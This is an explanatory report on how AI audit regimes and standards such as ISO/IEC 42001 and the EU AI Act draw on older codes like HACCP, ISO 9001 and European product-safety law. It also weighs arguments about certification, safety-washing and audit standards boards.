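# How AI safety standards and audit regimes develop from existing industry codes

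## What standards, codes and audits are, and why new ones copy old ones

An AI safety standard sets out what a company should do when it builds, tests or runs an AI system to prevent the system from causing serious harm. An audit regime determines who checks whether the company meets the standard, who oversees those checkers, and why the company accepts these arrangements. Both are recent in AI but long established in other industries. Outsiders have inspected food plants, aircraft, electrical goods and company accounts for generations, and most proposals for AI borrow from at least one of those fields. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They focus on frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose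 models.

People disagree about whether the rules for AI companies should be adapted from older regimes or written from scratch. The disagreement is hard to follow without defining some terms, because people use "standard", "certified" and "audited" loosely in everyday speech.

### The terms, using an electric kettle

An industry code is a set of rules of practice that companies, professional societies or trade bodies write for themselves, without a legislature. For example, a kettle makers' trade association might agree that every member's kettle will switch itself off when it boils dry. If a standards organisation takes up that rule, settles how hot the element may get and how to measure it, and publishes the result, the rule becomes part of a standard. A standard is a published set of agreed requirements or methods, and it is voluntary unless a law or a contract demands it. The International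 Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 60335-2-15, which covers kettles and other household appliances that heat liquids.

Two kinds of standard come up often in AI policy. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a maker follows it, its product is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. A management-system standard covers how an organisation sets policy, manages risk, checks itself and corrects faults, rather than the products it makes. ISO 9001 is the familiar example, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the equivalent for AI.

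ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary for this kind of checking, defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information about something and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. Someone has to set the requirements before the audit starts, or the auditor will not know what to look for. An audit can cover a product, a process, a service or a management system. In the kettle example, a laboratory might test a kettle by measuring the temperature of its element with a set procedure, while an auditor would visit the factory to see whether the kettles being made there still match the one the laboratory tested.

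If the results are good, the maker or an outside body issues a statement that the kettle meets the requirements. ISO/IEC calls this a declaration when it comes from the maker and certification when it comes from an outside body. Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. None of these statements is a legal guarantee by itself, and a certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate if it finds that the kettle no longer meets the requirements.

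ISO/IEC uses "attestation" as the umbrella term for all such statements. Accountants use it more narrowly, for a professional's signed conclusion on whether someone else's claim is fairly stated. For example, the kettle company might publish a figure for its carbon emissions and have an accountancy firm sign off on it. From here on, this report uses the accountants' meaning.

In Europe, a kettle maker can put the CE mark on its product based on its own declaration. It must keep technical documentation and accept legal responsibility if the product is unsafe. For high-risk products, an outside laboratory or certifier, known in EU law as a notified body, must also review the design. Market-surveillance authorities spot-check goods and can order recalls, which makes the self-declaration somewhat more credible. In the United States, many makers pay for the mark of Underwriters Laboratories (UL),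 which Brundage and colleagues report appears on 22 billion products a year. They also note that demand from buyers produced a large testing industry, but that full participation often required a legal mandate.

### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classes checks on a product by who does them. If a kettle maker's own engineers test a kettle, or a consultant tests it under the maker's control, that is a first-party activity. A department-store chain that sends an inspector before it places an order is a second party, because it has a user's interest in the kettle. Consumer groups and regulators who act for consumers are also second parties. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. Below, "audit" means a check by an outside party unless it is preceded by "internal".

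ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. A laboratory that depends on a kettle maker's fees can be formally independent and still have a reason to want the kettle to pass.

Verification confirms a claim about something that has already happened, such as "this kettle passed the boil-dry test in March". Validation confirms that a claim about future use is plausible, such as "this kettle will be safe in hotel rooms". The distinction matters for AI because a developer that calls a new model safe to release is making a claim about future use, including users and purposes it cannot list in advance, so the tests the model has passed support the claim but do not prove it.

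### Five parts of a regime

A working regime needs more than a standard and an auditor. This reference divides it into five parts:

- the requirements
- the method of checking
- the people who check
- the body that oversees those people
- whatever compels companies to comply

The breakdown is this reference's own and does not come from a standard. ISO/IEC has a related term, "conformity assessment scheme", which covers what is checked, against which requirements and by what method. A scheme need not include an overseer or a reason for companies to take part.

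For the kettle, the requirements are in the IEC standard, the method is a laboratory test plus a factory visit, the checker is a testing laboratory, and an accreditation body oversees the laboratory. Product-safety law and the retailers' contracts make compliance compulsory. Each of these five parts can be reused from an older regime, adapted, or new, so how far a regime builds on older codes is a matter of degree. For example, a regime may use another industry's method unchanged but need rewritten requirements and a new profession of checkers.

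### A worked example: food safety and the Apollo programme

Most of the world's large food companies use a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point, or HACCP, to keep their products safe. A plant lists the hazards that could enter a product, finds the points in the process where it can prevent or remove each one, and watches those points continuously. The points for cranberry sauce at the American producer Ocean Spray include washing the incoming berries, filters and metal detectors, a heat treatment and a check on acidity, according to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*.

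The HACCP method came almost entirely from outside the food industry. Pillsbury, a Minneapolis food company, joined the US space-food programme in 1959 and worked with the Army's laboratories at Natick, Massachusetts, and later with NASA. Paul Lachance of NASA set strict limits on bacteria in astronauts' food, which Pillsbury's lead scientist, the microbiologist Howard Bauman, had to meet. Manufacturers usually tested the finished product, but testing destroyed the food tested. Stier and Sperber (2009) recall in *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* that manufacturers had to test so much food that little remained to eat. During the Gemini flights, the team threw away many batches.

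NASA already had an alternative in the reliability guidelines that the Apollo Program Office had issued to all its contractors from 1963. These were partly based on a military technique called Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and work out what would follow. The guidelines were for spacecraft hardware, but NASA also counted food as critical to the mission, so Lachance and Bauman applied them to food. The idea of a critical control point also came from engineering. Stier and Sperber write that it apparently began with munitions makers, who needed their shells to go off reliably.

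The requirements needed adapting because pathogens differ from mechanical faults. The first version had three principles, which were to analyse the hazards, determine the critical control points and monitor them. Pillsbury soon added limits for each point and corrective actions for when a reading falls outside them. In 1992, parallel reports from an American advisory committee and the hygiene committee of the Codex Alimentarius, the international food-standards body, added verification and documentation. The two groups harmonised their texts in 1997. The resulting seven principles are deliberately general, and each plant works out the details for itself. For example, the three North American factories that make Honey Nut Cheerios each have a separate plan.

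**The inspectors** were experienced staff who had been retrained. In September 1972, at the request of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Pillsbury ran a course for FDA inspectors, with 11 days of classes and 10 days in canning plants. The regulator learned its method from a company it regulated. Inspectors' jobs changed more under the 1996 meat and poultry rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*, issued by the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS). FSIS inspectors had until then approved a plant's production decisions, down to blueprints and equipment. Under the new rule, the plant took responsibility for those decisions, and the inspectors verified that its controls worked.

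Sources disagree about how much practice changed. Stier and Sperber wrote in 2009 that there had been no significant move from brief inspections to audits of records in the 25 years after a National Academy of Sciences committee recommended one. But an FDA adviser told NASA in an interview that plants once had no duty to keep safety records, and that inspectors now read large volumes of them.

Private checks developed alongside public ones. The big American producers adopted HACCP-like systems before the law required it and made their suppliers do the same, which is second-party checking. In 1998, the British retailers' trade association published a food standard that required suppliers to use HACCP, and outside certifiers audit factories against it.

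Most of the overseers were existing bodies. The FDA and FSIS supervised their own inspectors, and accreditation bodies that had developed for other products began to oversee food certifiers. Only the American advisory committee on microbiological criteria was new, and it was responsible for the method, not the inspectors.

Rules requiring the approach came late and in bursts. Speakers presented it at a food-protection conference in Denver in April 1971 (Food Safety News gives the date), and the industry did not rush to adopt it. That July the Bon Vivant company shipped tins of vichyssoise containing botulinum toxin. One man died and his wife was paralysed for months, according to The Takeout's *The Deadly Soup Recall That Ended An Old-School Brand* (NASA's history reports two deaths from canned soup that summer). The National Canners Association then asked the FDA for regulation, and rules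 for low-acid canned food followed in 1973.

For roughly two decades, canned food was the only food under such rules. In 1993, undercooked beef patties at Jack in the Box restaurants killed four children and made 732 other people ill, according to the National Law Review. The meat industry then lobbied for regulation to win back its customers. FSIS, which estimated that bacteria on meat and poultry caused up to 4,000 deaths a year, published its final rule on 25 July 1996. Plants with 500 or more employees had to comply by January 1998, smaller ones by January 1999, and the smallest by January 2000. The rule covered about 6,500 federally inspected plants and 2,550 state-inspected ones, according to Quality Assurance Magazine. A 2011 law extended similar duties to the remaining food producers that register with the FDA, and it took effect for the last of them in 2018.

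Stier and Sperber nonetheless hold that HACCP became established as a voluntary industry programme, with little help from government mandates. That is probably right for multinational companies, but it is harder to believe for a meat plant with nine employees.

The evidence that HACCP worked is weaker than its reputation. NASA's history reports that known outbreaks of Salmonella generally increased between the early-to-mid 1990s and the early 2000s, while the number of confirmed cases in them fell. Detection of outbreaks improved over the same years, so a raw count of them is weak evidence either way. Stier and Sperber attribute most remaining failures to poor cleaning and plant design, not to HACCP. They may well be right, but if every failure is attributed to something else, we can't learn much from the record about whether HACCP works.

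### Why institutions copy

Lachance and Bauman had a feeding problem to solve by a deadline, and they used the reliability method because it was already available. They did not intend to write food law. Much institutional copying starts this way, and social scientists have described several forces that sustain it.

Economic historians use the term "path dependence" when an early choice makes it harder to switch later, even to something better. By 1975 Pillsbury had finished computerising its HACCP-based specifications for ingredients and products, and the FDA had inspectors who knew the method and a regulation built on it. Switching to a rival method would have meant rewriting the specifications, retraining the inspectors and replacing the regulation. When regulators later turned to food allergens, they worked within the same preventive framework.

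The American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983) that three pressures make organisations in the same field grow alike.

- *Coercive* pressure comes from the state or from an organisation on which others depend, as when the large food producers told their suppliers to adopt HACCP.
- *Mimetic* pressure comes from uncertainty: a company that does not know what will work copies one that seems to. Food companies that followed the canners into HACCP before any rule applied to them are a fair example.
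- *Normative* pressure comes through training and professional networks, and the 1972 course for FDA inspectors is about as pure a case as one could find.

DiMaggio and Powell added that organisations can converge in this way without getting better at their work. A borrowed audit regime may spread because it looks responsible, and in that case its spread is poor evidence that it makes anyone safer.

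In "A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change" (2010), the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguish four ways that existing rules change. American meat inspection has examples of all four.

| Route | What happens | Case from meat inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | New rules go on top of old ones that stay in force | HACCP plans and Salmonella limits joined the government inspection already under way in plants |
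| Conversion | Old rules or staff serve a new purpose | Inspectors who had approved plants' decisions began to verify plants' own controls |
| Drift | The rules stay the same while circumstances change | Inspection by eye and nose continued although bacteria that nobody can see had become a leading hazard |
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | FSIS set about replacing fixed cooking times and temperatures with performance standards |

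Mahoney and Thelen argued that layering and drift are more likely where defenders of the old rules can block reform, and that displacement and conversion are more likely where they cannot. Loose enforcement favours drift and conversion because it leaves officials room to reinterpret a rule. If they are right, a country where strong interests oppose new AI legislation will probably add to its existing rules, and let some of them gradually become less effective, well before it replaces them.

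### When something new is more likely

Copying has limits, and the history suggests three conditions under which people build something new.

The old form may have lost its credibility. Testing finished food had plainly failed by the early 1960s, at least for astronauts. Disasters often discredit the old form, and Brundage and colleagues list several. The United States began requiring drug makers to get approval before selling a medicine only after the sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937 killed more than 100 people. A mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 led to much stricter aviation standards. They also list an exception, in which some aviation certification became compulsory in 1926 because industry leaders wanted it. The leaders believed passengers would not pay to fly in aircraft they thought unsafe.

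Existing checkers may also lack the necessary skill, but this does not always lead to a new institution. Three weeks of training were enough to start the FDA's inspectors on HACCP. The gap in skill looks wider in AI. Britain and the United States have set up government bodies that test models before release, and there is now a small group of evaluators, which are outside organisations that test AI models or review a developer's safety work.

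Finally, the hazard may differ in kind. HACCP works where a plant has a decisive step, such as pasteurisation, that kills the pathogens. It never transferred well to farms or home kitchens, which have no such step, and Stier and Sperber say that hopes of pathogen-free raw meat and fresh produce could not be met. Anyone who wants to apply a method like this to AI has to ask whether AI development has a comparable step.

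The historical record is biased because people write histories of the codes that succeeded, and codes that nobody adopted leave few traces. In the case of HACCP, Sperber and NASA both had reason to be pleased with it. Sperber joined Pillsbury in 1972 to carry out its first hazard analyses for consumer products, and NASA was celebrating one of its own spin-offs. A historian writing in 1990, though, would have described HACCP as a niche rule for tinned food that had failed to spread. Without a count of the codes that people tried and dropped, nobody can say what share of borrowed regimes succeed, and a few famous successes will make borrowing look safer than it is.

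### Two positions on AI

Brundage and colleagues call for AI developers and auditors to quickly adopt the best practices of more mature industries. They draw on food and product testing, aviation, financial auditing and penetration testing (where hired hackers attack a client's systems to find the weak points). Speed matters to them partly because food safety had a century of research behind it, and they think AI needs a comparable investment in far less time. They also argue that publication alone cannot create trust, because developers have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential. Financial auditors have shown that outsiders can examine sensitive records and publish a conclusion without disclosing the records. Finally, they expect the norms about access and disclosure that companies accept now to shape what later law can realistically demand.

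The paper says the older regimes are not gold standards. It discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, where regulators left too much certification to the manufacturer, and the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard. It proposes graded levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much confidence it supports, and a new body to audit the auditors. Some of the co-authors work for evaluators or for UL Solutions, a product-certification company, and such organisations could gain business from the plan, though the paper notes that authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim.

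By contrast, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the current approach to writing AI audit standards is actively harmful, because scattered groups publish inconsistent standards and no one has the authority to retire obsolete ones as the technology changes. ChatGPT's underlying model and then its modes of use changed within a year. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT chained together copies of a text-only model to pursue multi-step plans, a use that no internal audit of the model had tested for. The paper also argues that if compliance costs money, fixed numerical limits give companies an incentive to stay just under them.

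They also object to companies writing their own rules, and point out that nobody would accept a business that set its own accounting standards. They regard voluntary industry efforts such as the "Responsible AI Maturity Model" that Microsoft has promoted as near-explicit attempts to head off regulation. The danger is safety-washing, where an audit improves a company's reputation more than its conduct. They propose a standing board, open to industry but independent of it, that keeps revising the standards and issues guidance as new cases arise, much as accounting boards do.

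Both groups rely on path dependence. Brundage and colleagues count on good early practice becoming entrenched, while Manheim and colleagues fear that poor and fragmented practice will. They differ on which of the five parts should come first. Manheim and colleagues insist that AI must copy the way other fields govern their standards, and would start by importing the method of checking and the people who do it. Brundage and colleagues want a new overseer, and would start with the body that keeps the requirements current.

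The evidence since 2024 gives some support to the worry about fragmentation. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has, and assessments typically ran under one-off confidential contracts. There is less support for the idea that a board would fix this. Manheim and colleagues admit that a board would not by itself prevent industry capture, and their own example of digital securities, where official standards could not keep up with what people were building, gives little reason for optimism. HACCP got its standing committees only after some fifteen years of use, when it already had five principles that worked and an industry that knew them. Whether AI can safely follow the same order depends on how much damage an immature regime would let through in the meantime.

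## Management-system standards: from military quality rules to ISO/IEC 42001

The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, shares much of its wording with older standards on product quality, information security and the environment. All of them are management-system standards, a type of standard that began in American weapons contracts in the 1950s. Armed forces, exporters and large companies each adapted it to their own needs before it was applied to AI.

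### From weapons contracts to ISO 9001

In 1959, the US Department of Defense issued a specification, MIL-Q-9858, for contractors who built complex equipment. It addressed the same problem that Pillsbury had with astronauts' food. Beckerdite (1992), in *The Use of International Standards Organization ISO 9000 Quality Assurance Standards*, quotes a note from MIL-Q-9858A, the version then in force. According to the note, inspection and testing alone could not ensure that complex systems met the contract's requirements at a reasonable cost, so controlling the manufacturing work was also essential.

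The contractor had to set up and document a quality programme that ran from design to on-site installation. A government representative reviewed the programme and could reject it if its procedures did not achieve their objectives. The programme existed to make sure that the contractor delivered what the contract called for. The contract set the requirements for the product, such as an aircraft's minimum speed or an engine's maximum weight.

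NATO adopted the American provisions in 1968 as AQAP-1, and the British Ministry of Defence adopted AQAP-1 in 1970, according to the National Research Council's *Elements of ISO 9000* (1998). Allies who bought from each other's factories had reason to want one set of rules. Little of substance changed at this stage because the buyer was still a government.

The larger change came when the rules spread beyond defence. Other big customers began to demand quality programmes from their suppliers, but each set its own requirements and did its own audits, so a supplier with thirty customers could face thirty audits of the same factory. This duplication led to demand for a single certificate, according to teaching notes for the University of Plymouth's *Quality Management and Safety Engineering*. BSI, the British standards body, responded in 1979 with BS 5750, based on the NATO documents. One outside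 certifier could now check a supplier on behalf of all its customers.

The British government encouraged this. An official inquiry, the Warner report, had called for greater use of standards in public purchasing and for simpler quality-assurance procedures. A minister replied that the major purchasing departments were giving the purchasing part high priority (Hansard, 1980). Two years later, Lord Cockfield told the House of Lords that standards backed by quality assurance had a central role in making British industry competitive (Hansard, 1982). The state did much of the early promotion of ISO 9001, first as a buyer of weapons and later as a promoter of exports, although *A Standard Fit for Neoliberalism* (Gibbon and Henriksen, 2012) notes that social scientists commonly link the spread of standards and audits with a shrinking state.

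ISO adopted BS 5750 almost unchanged in 1987, according to course notes from the University of Pittsburgh. ISO 9001, the most comprehensive of the resulting standards, covered design, production, installation and servicing. Quality Digest reports that some American phrasing had survived almost word for word through the NATO and British versions. Many exporters believed they would need a certificate to do business in the new European single market.

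The Pentagon then had to decide whether to accept ISO 9001, which descended from its own specification. Beckerdite, a US Navy officer, compared the two texts paragraph by paragraph and found no significant difference in what they covered, but their styles differed. The American text was meant to list every situation that might arise, while ISO 9001 used short sentences and the phrase "as appropriate". He preferred ISO 9001 and thought the military specification was an attempt to inspect quality into products. That criticism seems a little unfair, because the limits of inspection were the specification's stated reason for existing.

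ISO 9001 also did not give the government the right to reject a supplier's programme, and the Department planned to add its own requirements to contracts where it found the standard inadequate. The looser wording let software companies and service businesses use a standard that originated in arms manufacturing, but it also gives auditors fewer specific requirements to hold a company to.

### Information security started with a company code

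In information security, companies wrote down their own practices before certification was introduced. In the early 1990s a group of large British companies, including BT, Shell, Unilever and Midland Bank, worked on a practical guide to protecting information, according to BSI's *Information Security* (2002). BSI names Shell only as one member of the group, but in a popular account Shell donated its internal security policy as the starting text, so it is uncertain how much came from a single company. The government's trade department also took part, and O'Reilly's *ISO 27001* dates the start of the working party to 1992.

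BSI published *Information security management*, better known as BS 7799, in 1995. It was a code of practice that gave advice, and at first it had no accredited certification. BSI later added a second part with requirements that an auditor could check. The SANS Institute (2004) dates this part to February 1998, though other accounts put it a year earlier or later. According to Packt's *ISO 27001's origin*, a 2002 revision added the "plan, do, check, act" cycle from quality management. ISO published its own version as ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005.

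The security standard therefore combines controls that large companies already used with a management system from the ISO 9001 line of standards. Controls are specific measures, such as naming who is responsible for security. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same combination.

In *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards*, Humphries (2024) estimates that more than 500,000 organisations have held a security certificate over 25 years. Humphries led the standard's development and wrote the paper to celebrate it. ISO's annual survey, which counts only certificates in force, found about 71,500 for ISO/IEC 27001 and roughly 1.27 million for ISO 9001 at the end of 2022, before ISO/IEC 42001 existed.

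### The shared outline

ISO's management-system standards once differed in layout, which was a nuisance for companies certified to several of them. Since 2012, ISO has given new and revised standards a common outline, now called the harmonized structure. Their clauses have the same numbers and titles, and many definitions and sentences are identical. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and terms, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements.

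ISO's *Information technology* (2023), better known by its number, ISO/IEC 42001, follows this outline.

| Clause | Common to the family | Added for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Decide what the system covers and whose expectations matter | State the company's role, such as developer, provider or user of AI |
| 5 Leadership | Top managers set a policy and assign responsibilities | The policy concerns AI |
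| 6 Planning | Identify risks, set objectives, plan changes | Risk criteria, AI risk assessment and treatment, impact assessment |
| 7 Support | Provide resources, skills and documents | Little |
| 8 Operation | Carry out the plans | Repeat the risk and impact assessments |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit internally, report to managers | Little |
| 10 Improvement | Correct faults and remove their causes | Little |

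Some of the shared text looks odd in an AI standard. Every organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 must determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it, because ISO has added this requirement to its management standards generally.

Even clause 6 is largely familiar from ISO/IEC 27001, which already required companies to assess risks, choose controls, compare their choices with a list in an annex and justify any omissions. The main addition to the numbered clauses is the impact assessment. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, expects it to take much the same form as the assessments that companies already carry out for data protection.

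### What the AI standard adds

Most of the AI content is in the annexes. The requirements in clauses 4 to 10 take up about 12 of the standard's 51 pages. Annex A lists 38 controls in four pages, and Annex B has another 25 pages of guidance on implementing them.

The controls fall into nine groups. Some are general good management practice, such as having an AI policy and giving staff a way to report concerns. Others are more technical and require a company to record where its data came from and how it prepared them, keep event logs while a system runs, verify the system before it goes live, and have a way to tell users about incidents. Still others cover how the company divides responsibility with its suppliers and customers.

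A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls, and it can add its own. It first decides which controls it needs for its own risks, then checks that list against Annex A for omissions. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. For example, a company that only buys finished AI tools could reasonably leave out controls on preparing training data.

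For the impact assessment, the company must work out how a system could affect individuals, groups and societies, including people who may never have dealt with the company. It must consider the effects of deploying the system, of using it as intended, and of misusing it in foreseeable ways. For a coding assistant, the assessment would cover mistakes in software that other people rely on and criminals' use of the assistant to write malware. The company documents the results, takes them into account in its risk assessment, and repeats the impact assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

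Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and its own managers approve whatever risk remains. The standard itself sets no limit on harm. Davies calls it light on detail and thinks it will suit organisations that are already building their own frameworks better than those that want a complete template. He also warns that it is no substitute for complying with local law. Europe's standards bodies took up a separate quality-management standard for the EU's AI Act.

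### How a developer gets certified

Suppose a developer sells an AI assistant to businesses and also runs a free consumer app. The developer first writes a scope statement for its management system, which may cover only the business product. If the management system covers a single division, "top management" means the people who run that division, so the chief executive need not be involved.

Some companies pay for a trial audit before the real one. BSI sells one, and *Complement ISO 42001* (Kothuri, 2025) lists the documents that go with it: a description of the AI systems, a list of services and sites, the AI policy and objectives, the statement of applicability, a manual and draft procedures. The same auditor may do both audits.

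The certification audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the documents and judges whether the company is ready. In the second, she visits the company, interviews staff and traces sample cases through the records. She might pick last spring's model update, compare the date of its impact assessment with the release date, and find out who accepted the remaining risks. Then she might ask the engineers to show her the event logs described in the assessment.

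A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. If one new voice feature has no impact assessment and everything else is in order, the auditor will probably record a minor nonconformity, and the company must find the cause and plan a correction. If the company has never done an internal audit, that is a major nonconformity, which it must fix before it can get a certificate.

The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the system, and does a fuller audit before renewal. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets extra rules for certifiers.

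This timetable suits a factory that makes the same car part for a decade, but a frontier developer may release several models between two audit visits. Although the developer should carry out a new impact assessment for each significant change, an outside auditor will see that assessment months after the release, and only if the audit sample includes it.

### What a certificate covers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to have one. Schellman, an accredited American certifier, issued it. Anthropic lists the certificate with ISO/IEC 27001 and an accountants' report on its security controls on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API. It discusses its consumer products on a different page, which does not prove that the certificate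 excludes them. Customers can check the certificate's scope statement to find out.

Other large companies also announce certification for particular services, so it would be misleading to say that Microsoft as a whole is certified. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 for four products, including Bedrock, through which it offers other developers' models. Microsoft announced one in March 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version.

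A certificate is of some use to customers because it shows that an outsider has checked that the company assigned responsibility for AI risks, assessed them by a repeatable process, kept records and audited itself. A hospital choosing between two suppliers of a transcription tool might well prefer the certified one.

The certificate is much less useful for judging whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The standard contains no test for that ability and no limit on it, and the certifier does not have to try the model. If the developer identified weapons as a foreseeable misuse, the auditor can check that it followed its own procedure. If it left out such an obvious danger, a good auditor should object. But a developer that tested its models for months and one that concluded in two pages that the risk was low could both receive the same certificate. Developers deal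 with such dangers mainly in their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's announcement presents the certificate as building on its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### The American framework that nobody can certify

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions. "Map" means finding out what a system is for and whom it could affect, "measure" means testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. "Govern" covers the policies and responsibilities that support the other three.

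Much of the NIST framework overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, which refers to it in a note on companies' roles, but the two differ in form. The NIST framework is voluntary and describes outcomes that an organisation might aim for. It has no set of requirements against which an auditor could pass or fail a company. A company can say that it uses the framework, but it cannot get a certificate from NIST. The framework is free, though, and a small company can use the parts it needs without paying an auditor.

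NIST planned to formally review the framework by 2028, but in July 2025 the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Such a revision would change which harms the framework names but not its four functions. It would also put NIST at odds with ISO on climate change, a subject neither document had to cover in order to deal with AI.

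### Do management standards change what companies do?

Early evidence came mostly from asking companies that had already paid for a certificate. The article *BS 5750* reports a survey of 80 Scottish manufacturers registered to the British standard. The 65 per cent that replied, about 52 companies, were not getting all the benefits that BSI had advertised. With so few replies and no unregistered companies for comparison, the survey can't show whether the standard caused the benefits they did get.

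David Levine and Michael Toffel used a better design in "Quality Management and Job Quality" (2010). In a study of nearly 1,000 companies in California, they compared those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, sales, employment and average earnings grew faster at the adopters. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not.

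Matching removes only the differences that researchers can observe, so it can't rule out that better-run companies were more likely to adopt the standard. The growth in sales also has another possible explanation: if big customers buy only from certified suppliers, a certificate will bring in orders even if nothing in the factory improves. The injury results are the most relevant to safety and the weakest, although ISO 9001 was never meant to prevent injuries.

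ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, allows a more direct test because researchers can measure whether it serves its public purpose. In "Covenants with Weak Swords" (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American industrial sites and found that certified sites cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. The result held after they accounted for each site's past emissions and compliance record and tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner sites were more likely to join. This is fairly good evidence that a management standard can change conduct even when its penalties are weak.

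### Paperwork or inspection

Critics say these standards check paperwork. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that modern audits often examine an organisation's system of control rather than the work itself, and that organisations respond by becoming good at producing records for auditors. An AI developer could similarly keep a complete set of impact assessments that its engineers never read.

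Defenders reply that an organisation without records is very hard to inspect. The National Research Council panel, which wanted the Pentagon to adopt ISO-style record-keeping for weapons tests, pointed out that writing a process down often exposes habits that staff apply inconsistently. It also wanted decisions recorded with the data behind them, so that people could be held to account. If a model causes serious harm, a developer that follows ISO/IEC 42001 should be able to show investigators who approved its release, what test results they had seen and which risks they accepted.

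Both sides have a point, and which is right about a given regime depends largely on whether something outside the management system specifies what the product must do. MIL-Q-9858 worked alongside a contract that specified the weapon. The sites that Potoski and Prakash studied were all major sources of pollution under the US Clean Air Act, so they had legal duties with or without a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 keeps the management system but has no equivalent of the weapon's specification, so a developer writes its own criteria. The certificate would be worth considerably more if a law, a contract or a product standard limited what the model may do.

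## European product-safety law and the standards written for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act fills some of the gaps in ISO/IEC 42001 by setting requirements for certain AI systems instead of letting their makers choose them. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and took its structure from the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those laws, legislators decide what a safe product must achieve and private standards bodies work out how. The European Commission hoped to reuse international AI standards for the second task, but concluded that many were written to protect the companies that use AI rather than the people it affects.

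### The New Approach

Until the mid-1980s, the European Community wrote technical details, such as dimensions and test methods, into its laws. Every member state had to agree to each directive, and negotiations over a single type of product could last more than ten years.

In May 1985 ministers adopted a "New Approach", under which the law states only essential requirements, such as that a toy must not choke a small child, and European standards bodies write the detail in harmonised standards. A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, this presumption moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the product does not comply. A maker can ignore the standard, but then it has to prove compliance some other way.

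A 2008 revision, the New Legislative Framework, dealt mainly with how products are checked. It set common rules for accreditation and market surveillance, and it gave legislators a range of procedures to choose from, from the maker's own declaration to a full outside examination. It also tightened the requirements for notified bodies, the outside organisations that check riskier products. A member state designates each one and notifies the Commission, but most are private companies that the maker chooses and pays.

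A fraud by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) exposed a weakness in this arrangement. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the quality system PIP used to make breast implants. Its auditors announced their visits in advance, and PIP hid the cheap industrial silicone it was using instead of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, by which time roughly 300,000 women had the implants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices itself, though it had to act on evidence that something was wrong. An EU law on medical devices adopted that year made surprise audits compulsory.

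### What the AI Act does with it

The AI Act applies the New Approach to "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that already need an outside check under EU law, such as many medical devices. The second is AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The essential requirements for both groups cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must also run a quality management system.

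The content of the standards matters a good deal because the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires outside assessment of only some high-risk systems. The maker of an AI medical device goes to the notified body that would examine the device anyway, but a provider of software that ranks job applicants assesses its own system and signs its own declaration. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may require a notified body, and a provider can avoid that requirement by following harmonised standards in full.

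The standards written for the AI Act will have only an indirect effect on frontier AI developers. The Commission's request for standards left out the Act's duties on general-purpose models, as explained in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, an October 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research service. A separate code of practice covers those models. The standards become relevant when a company builds such a model into a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool.

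### Why the international standards did not fit

In May 2023, a year before the Act was final, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards bodies. It asked for standards on ten subjects, covering most of the essential requirements plus quality management and conformity assessment. In 2025 it issued a new request that matched the final law. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in June 2021. Its experts join through their national standards bodies.

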